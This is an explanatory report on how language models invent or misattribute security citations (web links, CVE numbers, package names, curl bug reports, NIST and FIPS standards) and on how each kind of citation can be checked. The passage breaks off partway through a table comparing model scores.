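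The web request can wrongly pass or fail a link. Some servers return a success code with a page that reads "not found" (a "soft 404"), so an invented link passes. Others block automated requests but show the page in an ordinary browser, so a working link fails. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) report that 6.6% to 17.0% of links, depending on the model, returned a 403 code, which means the server refused the request. When they tried such pages with an automated browser, 99.7% were live.

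The dead-link rate can depend on how researchers count links to a single website. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of the links from GPT-5.1, one of the models they tested, went to Reddit, which limits automated checks. They tried some of these links by hand and then counted them all as live, which gave the model a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

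The archive lookup depends on what the Wayback Machine has saved. After Google added numbered citations to Bard in May 2023, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bard Now Shows Citations Like Bing Chat* reported that a link in one example was already dead and that the archive had last recorded the page a year and a half earlier. Without that copy, a link check would have classed a real page as invented. The opposite error, classing an invented page as real, occurs when the archive has saved a "not found" page at that address.

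Rao and colleagues call their count of invented links a lower bound. Blocked requests and soft 404s can cause the count to miss invented links, but it also wrongly includes real pages that vanished before the archive saved them. The count is a lower bound only if the missed links outnumber the wrongly included ones.

The relevance label is a loose test because a page only has to be about the same subject as the claim. One of the false claims was that a VPN, which sends internet traffic through an encrypted connection, stops family members from seeing the browser history on a computer. A chatbot supported this claim with a page about whether online casinos track IP addresses. Chen and colleagues counted the page as relevant because it described how VPNs encrypt traffic, although it did not discuss the history stored on the computer.

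### Pages that contradicted the answer

More than a third of each chatbot's valid links came with answers that wrongly supported a claim. Chen and colleagues read all 20 pages that Bard linked to in such answers and a sample of ChatGPT's, apparently 42 pages, judging from the percentages.

Five of Bard's 20 pages and ten of ChatGPT's 42 contained the correct information. For example, ChatGPT agreed that private browsing deletes bookmarks made during the session, and linked to a Mozilla support page that says Firefox keeps them. Bard agreed that the data portability rules in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply to every business, and linked to the article that sets out the limits of those rules. These links would pass the existence check and be labelled relevant, but reading the pages would show that the answers were wrong.

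Chen and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise correct information. That may be true of Bard, but ChatGPT had not opened the Mozilla page.

Pages with false information were less common, at two of Bard's 20 and four of ChatGPT's 42. Most of the rest gave general information that did not answer the question, and a few were on other subjects. False information in the sources can therefore explain only a small share of the wrong answers that came with a working link.

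### Links in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots now answer security questions much better. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put each of 270 requests for advice from real conversations to five models ten times. GPT-5.5, which could search the web, gave good enough answers to 98% of the requests, while Llama 4, an open model, did so for 47%. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions based on Reddit posts. The average score was 82%, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. Both studies graded the text of the answers but not the links, so the evidence on links comes from a narrower security test and from studies of general questions.

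In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft reports asking a model where to log in to 50 brands' websites. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4.1. The model named 131 hostnames, and the brands did not control 34% of them. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and another 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

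An invented address is more dangerous here than in a bibliography, because a criminal can register the unused domain and put a fake login page there. A check that only tests whether the link loads would then pass it. Netcraft, a security company, was reporting its own test and asked specifically for login pages, so the 34% is not a general rate of bad links.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from everyday use, based on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. It classes a link as likely invented only if the server reported that the page did not exist and the archive had no copy. Timeouts and blocked requests are classed as "unknown". Among links that the chatbots had taken from search results, 2.0% of ChatGPT's were likely invented, 1.7% of DeepSeek's, 1.1% of Claude's and 0.3% of Grok's.

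Even these figures are probably too high. If a search engine returned a link, the chatbot did not invent it and the page had probably existed, so most of the "invented" links in this group may be pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. If so, the figures reflect false alarms from the archive lookup more than invention by the chatbots. ChatGPT's links from outside its search results had a lower rate, 1.0%.

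Rao and colleagues found higher rates with a less cautious rule, which counted most errors and timeouts as failures. They tested ten models from 2025 on research questions, and 3% to 13% of the links had neither a live page nor an archived copy. The combined rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was only 3.5%. *ReportBench* (2025) also includes an example of an invented link in a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind Google's agent.

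Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new address. They think OpenAI's agent may restrict its links to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, is the closest successor to the 2023 test in measuring whether links are relevant. They had 14 models write research reports, then used a program to open each link and a language model to judge whether the page was on the claim's subject. The table covers the 11 commercial models.

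| Test | Link does not work | Neither live nor archived | Off the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT without search | 72.9% | 67.7% | 18.3% of valid links |
| Chen and colleagues, Bard | 28.8% | 21.2% | 44.2% of valid links |
| Rao and colleagues, ten models | 5–18% | 3–13% | Not measured |
| Amani and colleagues, links from search results | 0.5–3.6%, plus 8–10% unknown | 0.3–2.0% | Not measured |
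| Onweller and colleagues, 11 models | 0–6% | Not measured | 4–19% |

If the relevance rates of Onweller and colleagues apply only to working links, multiplying them by the share of links that work, as was done for 2023, gives 76% to 94% of links both working and relevant, compared with 26% for ChatGPT and 44% for Bard. The gap is too large to be explained entirely by differences in questions and methods. Bard is the fairer baseline because it already had web access. Onweller and colleagues judged that the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, so support is now the weak point.

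A chatbot with access to search does not always use it, and any link it gives without searching comes from what it learned in training. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a search for 825 of them and GPT-5.3 for only 140.

A model can also check its own links before it answers. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a small tool that requests links and looks them up in an archive, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, but most of those probably worked, since 89% of a sample of 600 were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, benefited less. It ran the check but often proposed the same bad links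 again, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

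## Vulnerability numbers and vulnerability reports

A CVE number does not describe the flaw it identifies, so a model without search has to recall from its training which flaw the number refers to. For example, CVE-2016-3722 identifies a flaw in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically.

Security teams use these numbers to decide what to patch first. If a model invents a number, a lookup will usually expose the error. A real number with the wrong description is harder to notice, and a team that trusts the description may patch one product and leave another open to attack.

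### A hundred real numbers and a hundred invented ones

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT between April and June 2024. The researchers picked 100 real CVE numbers at random from GitHub's database of security advisories. They used a script to generate another 100 in the right format, such as CVE-2021-6365, and discarded any they found in NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

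The researchers entered each CVE number into ChatGPT with a fixed template, instructing it to return only a title, the affected product and version, a severity, a CWE class, a publication date and a description. One researcher then rated each advisory as "reliable" if somebody might believe it, or "unreliable" if it had inconsistencies, such as a publication year that differed from the year in the CVE number.

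By this standard, 96% of the advisories for real vulnerability numbers and 97% of those for invented ones counted as reliable. A believable advisory is therefore no evidence that its number is real. If half the numbers a team receives are invented, the chance that a believable advisory belongs to a real one is 96/(96 + 97), or 49.7%.

The advisories for real numbers were also nearly all wrong. The researcher compared their descriptions with the true ones and found 95% totally different, 3% quite different, 2% somewhat different and none similar. At least 91 of the 100 advisories were therefore both believable and totally different from the real record. All of them would pass a check that the number exists.

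Abdullah and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether each invented number was real or fake, and it flagged none of them as fake. They give no figures for how it classified real numbers, so ChatGPT may have answered "real" every time.

The experiment covers one product in spring 2024, and the ratings are one person's judgement. The template did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so the first test could not show whether ChatGPT would have abstained. The rule about years is also unsound. The researchers print GitHub's record of CVE-2016-3722 as an example of a real advisory, but its publication date is in 2022, so it would have failed their test. These weaknesses mostly affect the 96% and 97% figures. The finding that ChatGPT did not know what the real vulnerability numbers referred to rests on a comparison with the true records, and 95% is too high for a different rater to have changed the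 conclusion.

### From the description back to the number

ChatGPT did far better in the other direction, returning the right number for 94 of the 100 real advisories when given their text. The researchers call the other six numbers fake in the paper's abstract, but they counted an answer as false if any digit was wrong, so some of the six may belong to real records of other flaws.

The asymmetry probably arises because descriptions are more distinctive than numbers. The official description of CVE-2016-3722 names Jenkins, two version numbers and the "full name" field, a combination that hardly any other record has. The number differs by only one digit from CVE-2016-3721 and CVE-2016-3723, and a network that blends similar entries will easily confuse them. Databases also copy each other's descriptions word for word, so the training text may have contained the same sentence near the same number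 many times.

Abdullah and colleagues did not test this explanation. ChatGPT may simply have copied the CVE number, since the record they print begins with it and they do not mention removing that line before the test. But the six errors suggest that they did remove it, because a model would rarely fail to copy a number.

They also gave ChatGPT the advisories it had written. For those written from real numbers, it returned the original number in only one of 100 cases. This is mostly because of the earlier errors. If ChatGPT has described the wrong flaw, the original number is no longer the right answer.

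For the advisories ChatGPT had written from invented vulnerability numbers, ten of the numbers it returned (10%) were in the database, but they belonged to records unrelated to the invented numbers. Someone who checked only whether the numbers existed would have accepted all ten.

An invented CVE number is much more likely to match a real record by accident than an invented paper title, which almost never matches a real paper. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025) reports more than 21,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, and each year has only 99,999 possible numbers of up to five digits. A random number from that range would match a real record about one time in five.

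### Invented package names in 2026

The closest test of recent models concerns software packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested code written by five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in that code did not exist, about the same rate as for the best commercial models of 2024.

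The rate for CVE numbers could well be higher in a model without search, because a package name, unlike a CVE number, usually describes what it refers to. The models also tended to invent the same names, with 104 invented by all five. As with unused web domains, a criminal can register such a name and reach users of every model that suggests it. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware.

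A criminal cannot claim an invented CVE number in the same way, because only the numbering authorities can issue one. An authority may later assign the number to an unrelated flaw, and a check that the number exists will then pass.

### The record of a different flaw

A chatbot with search may still find the wrong record. When Fayyazi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a vulnerability number that did not exist, such as CVE-2027-30066, its web search often returned records from other years that ended in the same digits.

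They then tested what models do with a wrong record. They chose 500 serious vulnerabilities, 50 for each year from 2016 to 2025, and asked three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.2 3B) how an attacker could exploit each one. The question identified the vulnerability only by its CVE number, and was accompanied by the correct description from the NVD, a general definition of CVE numbers, the description of a different vulnerability, or no added text.

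Gemma's answers about CVE-2024-5756 show the effect:

| Text supplied with the question | Gemma's account of CVE-2024-5756 |
|---|---|
| None | An attacker can run code on VMware ESXi servers through a service called OpenSLP |
| A definition of CVE numbers | The same |
| The description of another flaw | A malicious link can trigger unauthorised actions in a WordPress plug-in called Digital Publications |
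| The correct description | An attacker can extract data through SQL injection in Email Subscribers, a different WordPress plug-in |

Only the last answer is right. The first contains the same kind of error that ChatGPT made in the 2024 experiment. In the third, the model accurately summarised the text it received, but that text was about something else.

To see how general this was, Fayyazi and colleagues measured how much of each answer came from the supplied text. A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A vector is linearly independent of a set of others if no weighted sum of them reproduces it. If an answer token's vector was not independent of the vectors in the question, the researchers attributed the token to the question. If it was independent of those vectors but not of the question's and supplied text's vectors combined, they attributed it to the text.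 They attributed the remaining tokens to the model's own knowledge.

The shares were nearly the same with the wrong description as with the right one, for both old and new vulnerabilities. The models usually based their answers on whatever record they received.

This measure is crude, probably close to a count of the words that the answer shares with the text, because the researchers took the vectors from the model's input layer, where they encode only the token and its position. It does not show how often a model flagged the record as wrong. The models also had little chance to do so, because an NVD description does not normally contain its own CVE number. A model could have detected the mismatch only if it had memorized the flaw, and no model has memorized all of the more than 300,000 records.

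Fayyazi and colleagues suggest using their measure to audit answers. It separated answers based on the correct description from answers based on a general definition or on nothing, with 93% to 97% accuracy. It cannot detect a wrong record, because the answer follows a wrong record as closely as a correct one. A much simpler safeguard would be a program that compares the vulnerability number in the question with the one in the record before the model sees either.

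Models can also give the wrong number even when the input contains the right ones. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had older open models write rules for an intrusion detection system, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a known attack. The input included a map of the network and the CVE numbers that applied to each device. The researchers counted a rule as faulty if it contained an IP address from outside that network, or if its description referred to a vulnerability or exploit unrelated to those in the input.

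The share of faulty rules was 2.81% when the models worked from the vulnerability descriptions alone, and 12.91% when they also received published attack code. The code lengthened the average input from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000, and some of it contained example addresses that a model might copy. Wrong addresses were more common than wrong vulnerabilities, so the rate for CVE numbers alone was lower than these. Still, an analyst reads the rule's description when the alert goes off, and if the CVE number there is wrong, they will investigate a flaw that the attacker isn't using.

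### Looking up CVE-2016-3722

Suppose a model writes: "Update Jenkins LTS 1.651.1, because CVE-2016-3722 lets attackers tamper with builds." LTS stands for "long-term support", a version of Jenkins that changes less often than the main one. A lookup takes five steps:

| Step | Result for this claim | What the step can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format | Correct: "CVE", a four-digit year and at least four more digits | Malformed numbers |
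| 2. Existence | The CVE List has the number | Fabricated references, unless the number matches a real record by accident |
| 3. Status | Published | Outdated citations, if the CVE Program has since rejected the record |
| 4. Product and version | Jenkins before 2.3 and Jenkins LTS before 1.651.2, so 1.651.1 is affected | Irrelevant citations and wrong versions |
| 5. Claim | The flaw stops people from logging in and does not affect builds | Unsupported citations, and wrong digits that lead to a similar record |

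The claim passes four steps and fails the last.

The first step, checking the format, catches very little. In the ChatGPT experiment, a program generated all 100 invented numbers in the correct format. The year isn't much help either, because it records when an authority reserved or assigned the number, not when someone found the flaw.

For the second step, the CVE Program's list is a better place to look than the NVD, which leaves out numbers that an authority has reserved but not yet published, according to its *Vulnerability Status* page. OpenCVE's *CVE-2016-3722* (2016) page shows that Red Hat, a software company that also assigns CVE numbers, reserved that number on 30 March 2016. Jenkins disclosed the flaw on 11 May, so for six weeks the number was genuine but the NVD had no record of it.

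The same thing happens today with curl, a widely used program for transferring files over the internet. Its developers work on less serious vulnerabilities in public, so anyone can see a new CVE number as soon as they assign it. But they send the record to the CVE database only when they release the fix, which may be several weeks later, as curl's founder Daniel Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

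Reserved numbers can also mislead people into thinking that a model has leaked their details. Abdullah and colleagues cite a Reddit discussion about ChatGPT supposedly doing this, but their own results suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made the details up.

The third step is to determine whether the record is reserved, published or rejected, the three states listed in the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags* podcast. A rejected record stays on the list so that people can see that the number is no longer valid. The usual reasons for rejection are that the record duplicates another, that the requester withdrew it or that someone assigned it by mistake. A published record can have a "disputed" tag. A banner on NVD's *CVE-2016-3722* page marks the record as not a priority for "enrichment", which means only that NIST does not plan to add more detail.

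In the fourth step, the reader has to compare version numbers within the right series. Jenkins LTS 1.651.2 contains the fix even though its number is lower than 2.3, so a program that flagged every version below 2.3 would raise a false alarm. The NVD's list of affected products can also be longer than the description suggests. For this vulnerability, it includes two versions of OpenShift, a Red Hat product that the description does not mention.

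The fifth step requires somebody to read the record. Jenkins (2016) explains that users could freely edit their "full name" and that the program looked for a matching full name before a matching user name. A malicious user with several accounts could therefore stop someone else from logging in by giving one of those accounts a full name that matched that person's user name.

The flaw that does affect builds is CVE-2016-3721, whose number is one lower. Openwall (2016) reproduces both entries from the same Jenkins advisory. CVE-2016-3721 let a user pass unexpected settings to build scripts and so change what they did. The model's citation in this example is probably a garbled reference to that record. The advice to update is still sound, because version 1.651.1 does have the login flaw. But someone who used the citation to judge how urgent the update was would be assessing the wrong flaw.

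A model's answer can differ from a record without being wrong, because the databases themselves differ. The NVD published this record in May 2016, but CIRCL's *GHSA-3857-xm38-jmq2* (2022), a copy of GitHub's entry for the same flaw, is dated May 2022. GitHub rates the severity as moderate, while Red Hat's *CVE-2016-3722 jenkins* (2016) rates it as low. INCIBE's *CVE-2016-3722* (2016) page, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 4.3 out of 10 and puts the flaw in class CWE-264, whereas GitHub puts it in CWE-863. A model could get any of these details from a real source. The product, the affected versions and the effect of the flaw are the same in all these databases, so they make a better test.

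### Invented vulnerabilities in curl

A report of a new vulnerability has no CVE number to look up yet. Instead, it cites a function, a line of code or a crash in the program as evidence, and a model can invent those too.

Stenberg estimates that curl has up to 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. For years, the project paid people who found security flaws in it, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In May 2025, it received a report of a "novel exploit" in its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. Stenberg described the case at a conference, as Brockmeier (2026) recounts in *Open source security in spite of AI*. The report included a demonstration, details of the test system and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. But the supposedly flawed function did not exist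 in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

Many similar reports followed. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. A false report took minutes to generate, but the developers had to search the code to refute it.

The project tried several remedies, including public shaming, which helped a little. From May 2025, it asked reporters whether they had used AI and banned anyone who sent in what it judged to be "AI slop". Stenberg's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), said the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. According to Brockmeier, reporters soon stopped admitting to AI use, and banned users could open new accounts.

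At the end of January 2026, the curl project announced that it was ending its bounty. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a commercial platform for bounty programmes, to GitHub. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026, daniel.haxx.se), and the project returned to HackerOne without the bounty.

The reports then improved quickly. In April, Stenberg wrote that the project no longer had a problem with slop and that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, the same share as before the AI reports began. In October 2026, he wrote in *ignore the slop*, on daniel.haxx.se, that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

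This is one developer's account, and Stenberg doesn't publish a count of invented reports. But he had been one of the loudest critics of AI reports, so he had little reason to play the problem down. The remaining 84% or so of reports aren't necessarily invented, since he writes that far more of them than before describe real bugs that aren't security problems.

It is less clear why the invented reports stopped. Ending the bounty removed a motive for sending them, but Stenberg posted on 4 February that, judging by early figures, it might make little difference. In April he asked other projects, and developers from more than 25 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. curl's decision cannot explain the trend in other projects, so better models and tools are the likelier cause.

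The curl project had begun to receive useful AI-assisted reports before its bug bounty ended. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which searches for vulnerabilities with an AI agent, reported a real flaw, CVE-2025-9086. A few weeks later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with the AI tool ZeroPath. The developers made about 50 fixes based on his list.

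The project's difficulty is now the volume of good reports. *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg's newsletter, reported an average of one every 20 hours in April. That is about eight a week, of which one or two describe a real vulnerability.

### Why a demonstration is better evidence than a citation

A vulnerability report is one of the few security claims that a reader can test directly, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. In a guide on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asks people who report vulnerabilities to include a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script that the security team can run to trigger the flaw.

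The debugger output in the May 2025 report was only text, which a model can write as easily as a CVE number. If the developers run a script against their own copy of curl, the result doesn't depend on the reporter's honesty or on how the model works. The report also contained a demonstration, but no script can trigger a fault in a function that does not exist. Once the developers confirm a flaw, they can turn the script into a permanent test for the fix.

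A model's report that code is vulnerable is much weaker evidence. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested several models on 150 code samples, 72 of which were not vulnerable. The general-purpose models of 2026 wrongly reported a vulnerability in 15% to 46% of those 72. The paper promotes a specialised model, which had a rate of 10%, so its comparison may not be neutral. But even a 10% rate would mean many false alarms in a program the size of curl, where most of the code is not vulnerable.

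Stenberg wrote in October that AI reports now often come with good reproducers, which used to be hard for reporters to write. This probably helps explain why invented reports have become so rare, since when a model can run its own script, the result will show that a flaw isn't real before anyone sends the report.

A script that fails to reproduce a reported flaw is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because curl runs on more than 100 operating systems and the flaw may appear on only one of them or only with particular settings.

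Even a working script shows only that the program behaves in a certain way. The developers still have to decide whether that behaviour is a fault. In May 2026, the curl project received the results of a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

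Severity is also open to argument, because it depends on who could carry out the attack and what they would gain. Stenberg finds that severity assessments are still poor in AI reports, and in human ones too. In *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, Stenberg (2024) recounts how several security websites in December 2024 called a curl flaw, CVE-2024-11053, "critical" when the project had rated it low. Both the number and the flaw were real, so a lookup would have confirmed them.

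Some real bugs never receive a CVE number. In December 2025, the curl developers fixed a bug in certificate checking that could make the program accept the wrong certificate for a website whose name began with a dot, as in ".example.com". Such names are not valid in the internet's name system, so an attacker would normally need access to the victim's computer or network to exploit the bug. The developers decided that the risk was too small for a CVE number, partly because security teams around the world have to update their software in response to every new number. The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, which agreed with the developers in June 2026.

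## Security standards: the right document cited for the wrong requirement

Companies cite security standards as evidence for customers, auditors and regulators. One standard may contain hundreds of requirements, so its name doesn't show which ones a company has met. A chatbot can name a real standard and still attribute to it a requirement it doesn't contain, cite an edition the issuer has replaced, or present a recommendation as mandatory.

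### What a precise citation contains

A precise citation of a standard has seven parts. The example in this table is NIST's current rule on periodic password changes.

| Part | Example | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | NIST | Gives the rule the wrong authority, for instance by presenting a vendor's advice as a government guideline |
| Number | SP 800-63B | Sends the reader to another document, such as SP 800-63C, which covers logging in through another organisation |
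| Revision | 4 | Presents an old rule as current, or a new rule as long established |
| Clause or control | Section 3.1.1.2, item 6 | Points to a different requirement, so a company may document one rule and neglect another |
| Requirement level | "Shall not" | Turns advice into an obligation, or an obligation into advice |
| Scope | Passwords that a service checks centrally | Extends the rule to systems it does not cover |
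| Status | Current since August 2025 | Offers evidence that an auditor may reject |

The requirement level is easy to lose in a summary because it often depends on one word. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) defines the words NIST uses for requirement levels. "Shall" marks a requirement that permits no deviation, and "should" marks a recommendation. "Should not" marks something discouraged but not prohibited, and "may" marks something permitted.

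They also separate normative sections, which contain the requirements, from informative sections, which only explain. Their appendix on password strength is informative, so even an accurate quotation from it doesn't show that something is required.

The level can also differ between whole documents. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements companies must meet to be certified. ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on the 93 controls, or safeguards, listed in ISO/IEC 27001. A model that cites ISO/IEC 27002 for something a company "must" do has probably cited the wrong document.

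### Does NIST require regular password changes?

Suppose a model writes, "NIST SP 800-63B requires organisations to make users change their passwords every 90 days." The document is real and covers passwords, so checking that it exists won't catch the error. But revision 3 advised against requiring periodic password changes, and revision 4 prohibits it. The comparison below uses Grassi and colleagues for revision 3 and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* for revision 4.

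| | Revision 3 (2017) | Revision 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Section | 5.1.1.2 | 3.1.1.2 |
| Term | "Memorized secret" | "Password" |
| Periodic changes | Should not require them | Shall not require them |
| Change after evidence of a compromise | Shall force one | Shall force one |
| Rules about mixing character types | Should not impose them | Shall not impose them |
| Minimum length if the user chooses | 8 characters | 15 characters if the password is the only factor, otherwise 8 |

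A service with a 90-day rule went against a recommendation in revision 3 but could still conform to that revision, whereas it cannot conform to revision 4. A model therefore misstates the requirement if it cites revision 3 as banning such a rule or revision 4 as only advising against it.

Both revisions do require a change when there is evidence that an attacker has obtained the password. The words "shall force a change" are in the sentence right after the one about periodic changes. Quoting them without the condition can make the document appear to support the model's claim.

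As with RFC 9846, the new section numbers can lead to wrong citations. A model that updates the revision but keeps the old number, 5.1.1.2, cites a part of revision 4 about managing login sessions. A model that cites the new number with revision 3 sends the reader to section 3, which only refers to definitions in another document. A text search can fail too, because revision 4 replaced the term "memorized secrets" with "passwords", according to NIST's *Change Log*.

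A citation to "SP 800-63B" without a revision number is ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to revision 3, whose title page reads "NIST Special Publication 800-63B" with no revision number. NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, the official edition of revision 4, also says that it supersedes "SP 800-63B". But many people who cite the number alone today will mean revision 4.

TechSpot reported on a draft of revision 4 under which services must require passwords of at least 8 characters and should require at least 15. The final text requires at least 15 when the password is the only factor. A model that learned the rule from news about the draft could name the right revision and length but present the 15-character minimum as a recommendation instead of a requirement.

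People also commonly believe that NIST wants regular password changes. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still believed this. He asked NIST to add the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire", but the final rule does not include it. This is one person's impression, but if the belief is as common online as he found it at work, a model's training text will contain many confident statements of the old advice.

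The scope also limits what a correct citation can establish. Revision 4 covers people who log in to government systems. Revision 3 says that organisations outside government may use it voluntarily, so a private company with a 90-day rule isn't breaking a law, and a contract might require the rule. PINs that only unlock a device fall under a different section from passwords.

### What "FIPS 140-2 validated" covers

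A model might also write, "This VPN is secure because it uses a FIPS 140-2 validated module." FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. Laboratories test the modules, and a joint US and Canadian programme certifies those that conform.

The certificate applies to the module, not necessarily to the product around it. A VPN could contain a validated module and still have a flaw in its login page or send some traffic through unvalidated code. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, the programme also does not test algorithms outside the approved set, even if the module includes them, assess the supplier's reliability or ownership, or check the vendor's description of the module.

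Vendors sometimes claim only that a product uses approved algorithms. NIST says this does not meet the standard, even if the vendor holds certificates for the algorithms. A module can use a good algorithm and still handle its keys badly.

A buyer can infer little about whether a product is dangerous from its lack of a certificate. NIST says on an archived 2023 page that it regards unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, but this is a rule about what federal agencies may buy, not a finding that the encryption is weak.

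FIPS 140-2 is also out of date. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the US Secretary of Commerce approved its successor, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and the programme stopped accepting modules for new FIPS 140-2 certificates in April 2022. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026 (the page gives both the 21st and the 22nd).

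Nobody may cite a certificate as proof of compliance after NIST revokes it. If a certificate is historical instead, federal agencies should not choose the module for new systems, but according to NIST's standard warning, they may decide for themselves whether the risk of continued use is acceptable. "FIPS 140-2 validated" can therefore be true of an existing system but still be a poor reason to buy a new one.

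### Looking up a certificate

NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptography in the product. The buyer can then check the letter against NIST's public database.

OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is a good example. The details below come from NIST's *Certificate #4282* and OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, which both predate the September deadline.

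| Detail | Certificate #4282 | Question for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Module | OpenSSL FIPS Provider | Does the product use this module for all its cryptography? |
| Versions | 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 | Does the product contain one of these? |
| Standard | FIPS 140-2 | Is this acceptable for a new system? |
| End date | 21 September 2026 | Has the certificate moved to the historical list? |
| Overall level | 1, the lowest of four | Does the buyer need a higher level? |
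| Caveat | Valid only "when operated in FIPS mode", with no assurance about the strength of generated keys | Has someone turned this mode on? |

The version matters because security fixes change the code. When OpenSSL first obtained this certificate, Tom.III, a user on one of its mailing lists, pointed out that it covered version 3.0.0 although the current release was 3.0.7. The releases in between had fixed vulnerabilities, and he could not tell whether any of them affected the validated module. The certificate later covered newer versions, but any update can again make the current release newer than the certified one. A vendor may then have to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest fixes.

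OpenSSL also lists certificate #4985, which validates version 3.1.2 under FIPS 140-3 until March 2030. A model that recommends OpenSSL for a new federal system should cite that certificate, or a newer one, and the matching version.

The basic search in NIST's certificate database covers only active certificates, so readers need the advanced search to find historical and revoked ones. Someone who looks for a FIPS 140-2 certificate after it has moved to the historical list may get no result and wrongly conclude that a model invented it.

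A reader can just as easily make the opposite error and accept an invented certificate number because it matches a real certificate. In early December 2026, the active list contained 771 certificates, and the highest number on it was 5605. A random number from 1 to 5605 has about a one in seven chance of matching an active certificate, and most of the other numbers probably belong to historical or revoked ones. As with CVE numbers, the reader has to compare the name and version as well as the number.

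### Tests of models on compliance questions

A model can give correct compliance advice but support it with the wrong citation. For example, it might correctly advise against periodic password changes but cite section 5.1.1.2 of NIST SP 800-63B revision 4, when that section number comes from revision 3. Grading only the advice would miss the error.

Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, tested how well small models can judge a company's security policies. They collected three sets of real policy documents, along with certified auditors' verdicts on whether each set covered each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022. The auditors found that the first set covered 21 controls, the second all 93 and the third 55.

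The researchers split the policies into short passages. For each control, a search program selected five passages, and a model then generated a verdict on whether the policy conformed, with a reason. The researchers tested eight open models, all small enough to run on an ordinary processor, with 12 search methods, producing 26,784 verdicts.

A model that always answered "conforms" would have agreed with the auditors on 169 of the 279 controls, or 61%. Negi and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on controls that conformed and on those that didn't. On that measure, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

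The best model, IBM's Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 75.0%. Its other published scores imply that it correctly classified about 92% of conforming controls but only about 58% of nonconforming ones, so it would have rated a company's policy as adequate in about four in ten cases where the auditor had found a gap. The 3-billion-parameter version had a slightly lower balanced accuracy (73.4%) but appears to have found more than 70% of the gaps, which might make it the safer choice for a first review.

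An earlier study had tested how much of the guidance for the same controls various models could recall from memory. The six models with the highest recall all took part in ReCon:

| Model | Recall of the guidance | Balanced accuracy in ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 83.0% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80.7% | 54.3% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 80.3% | 73.4% |
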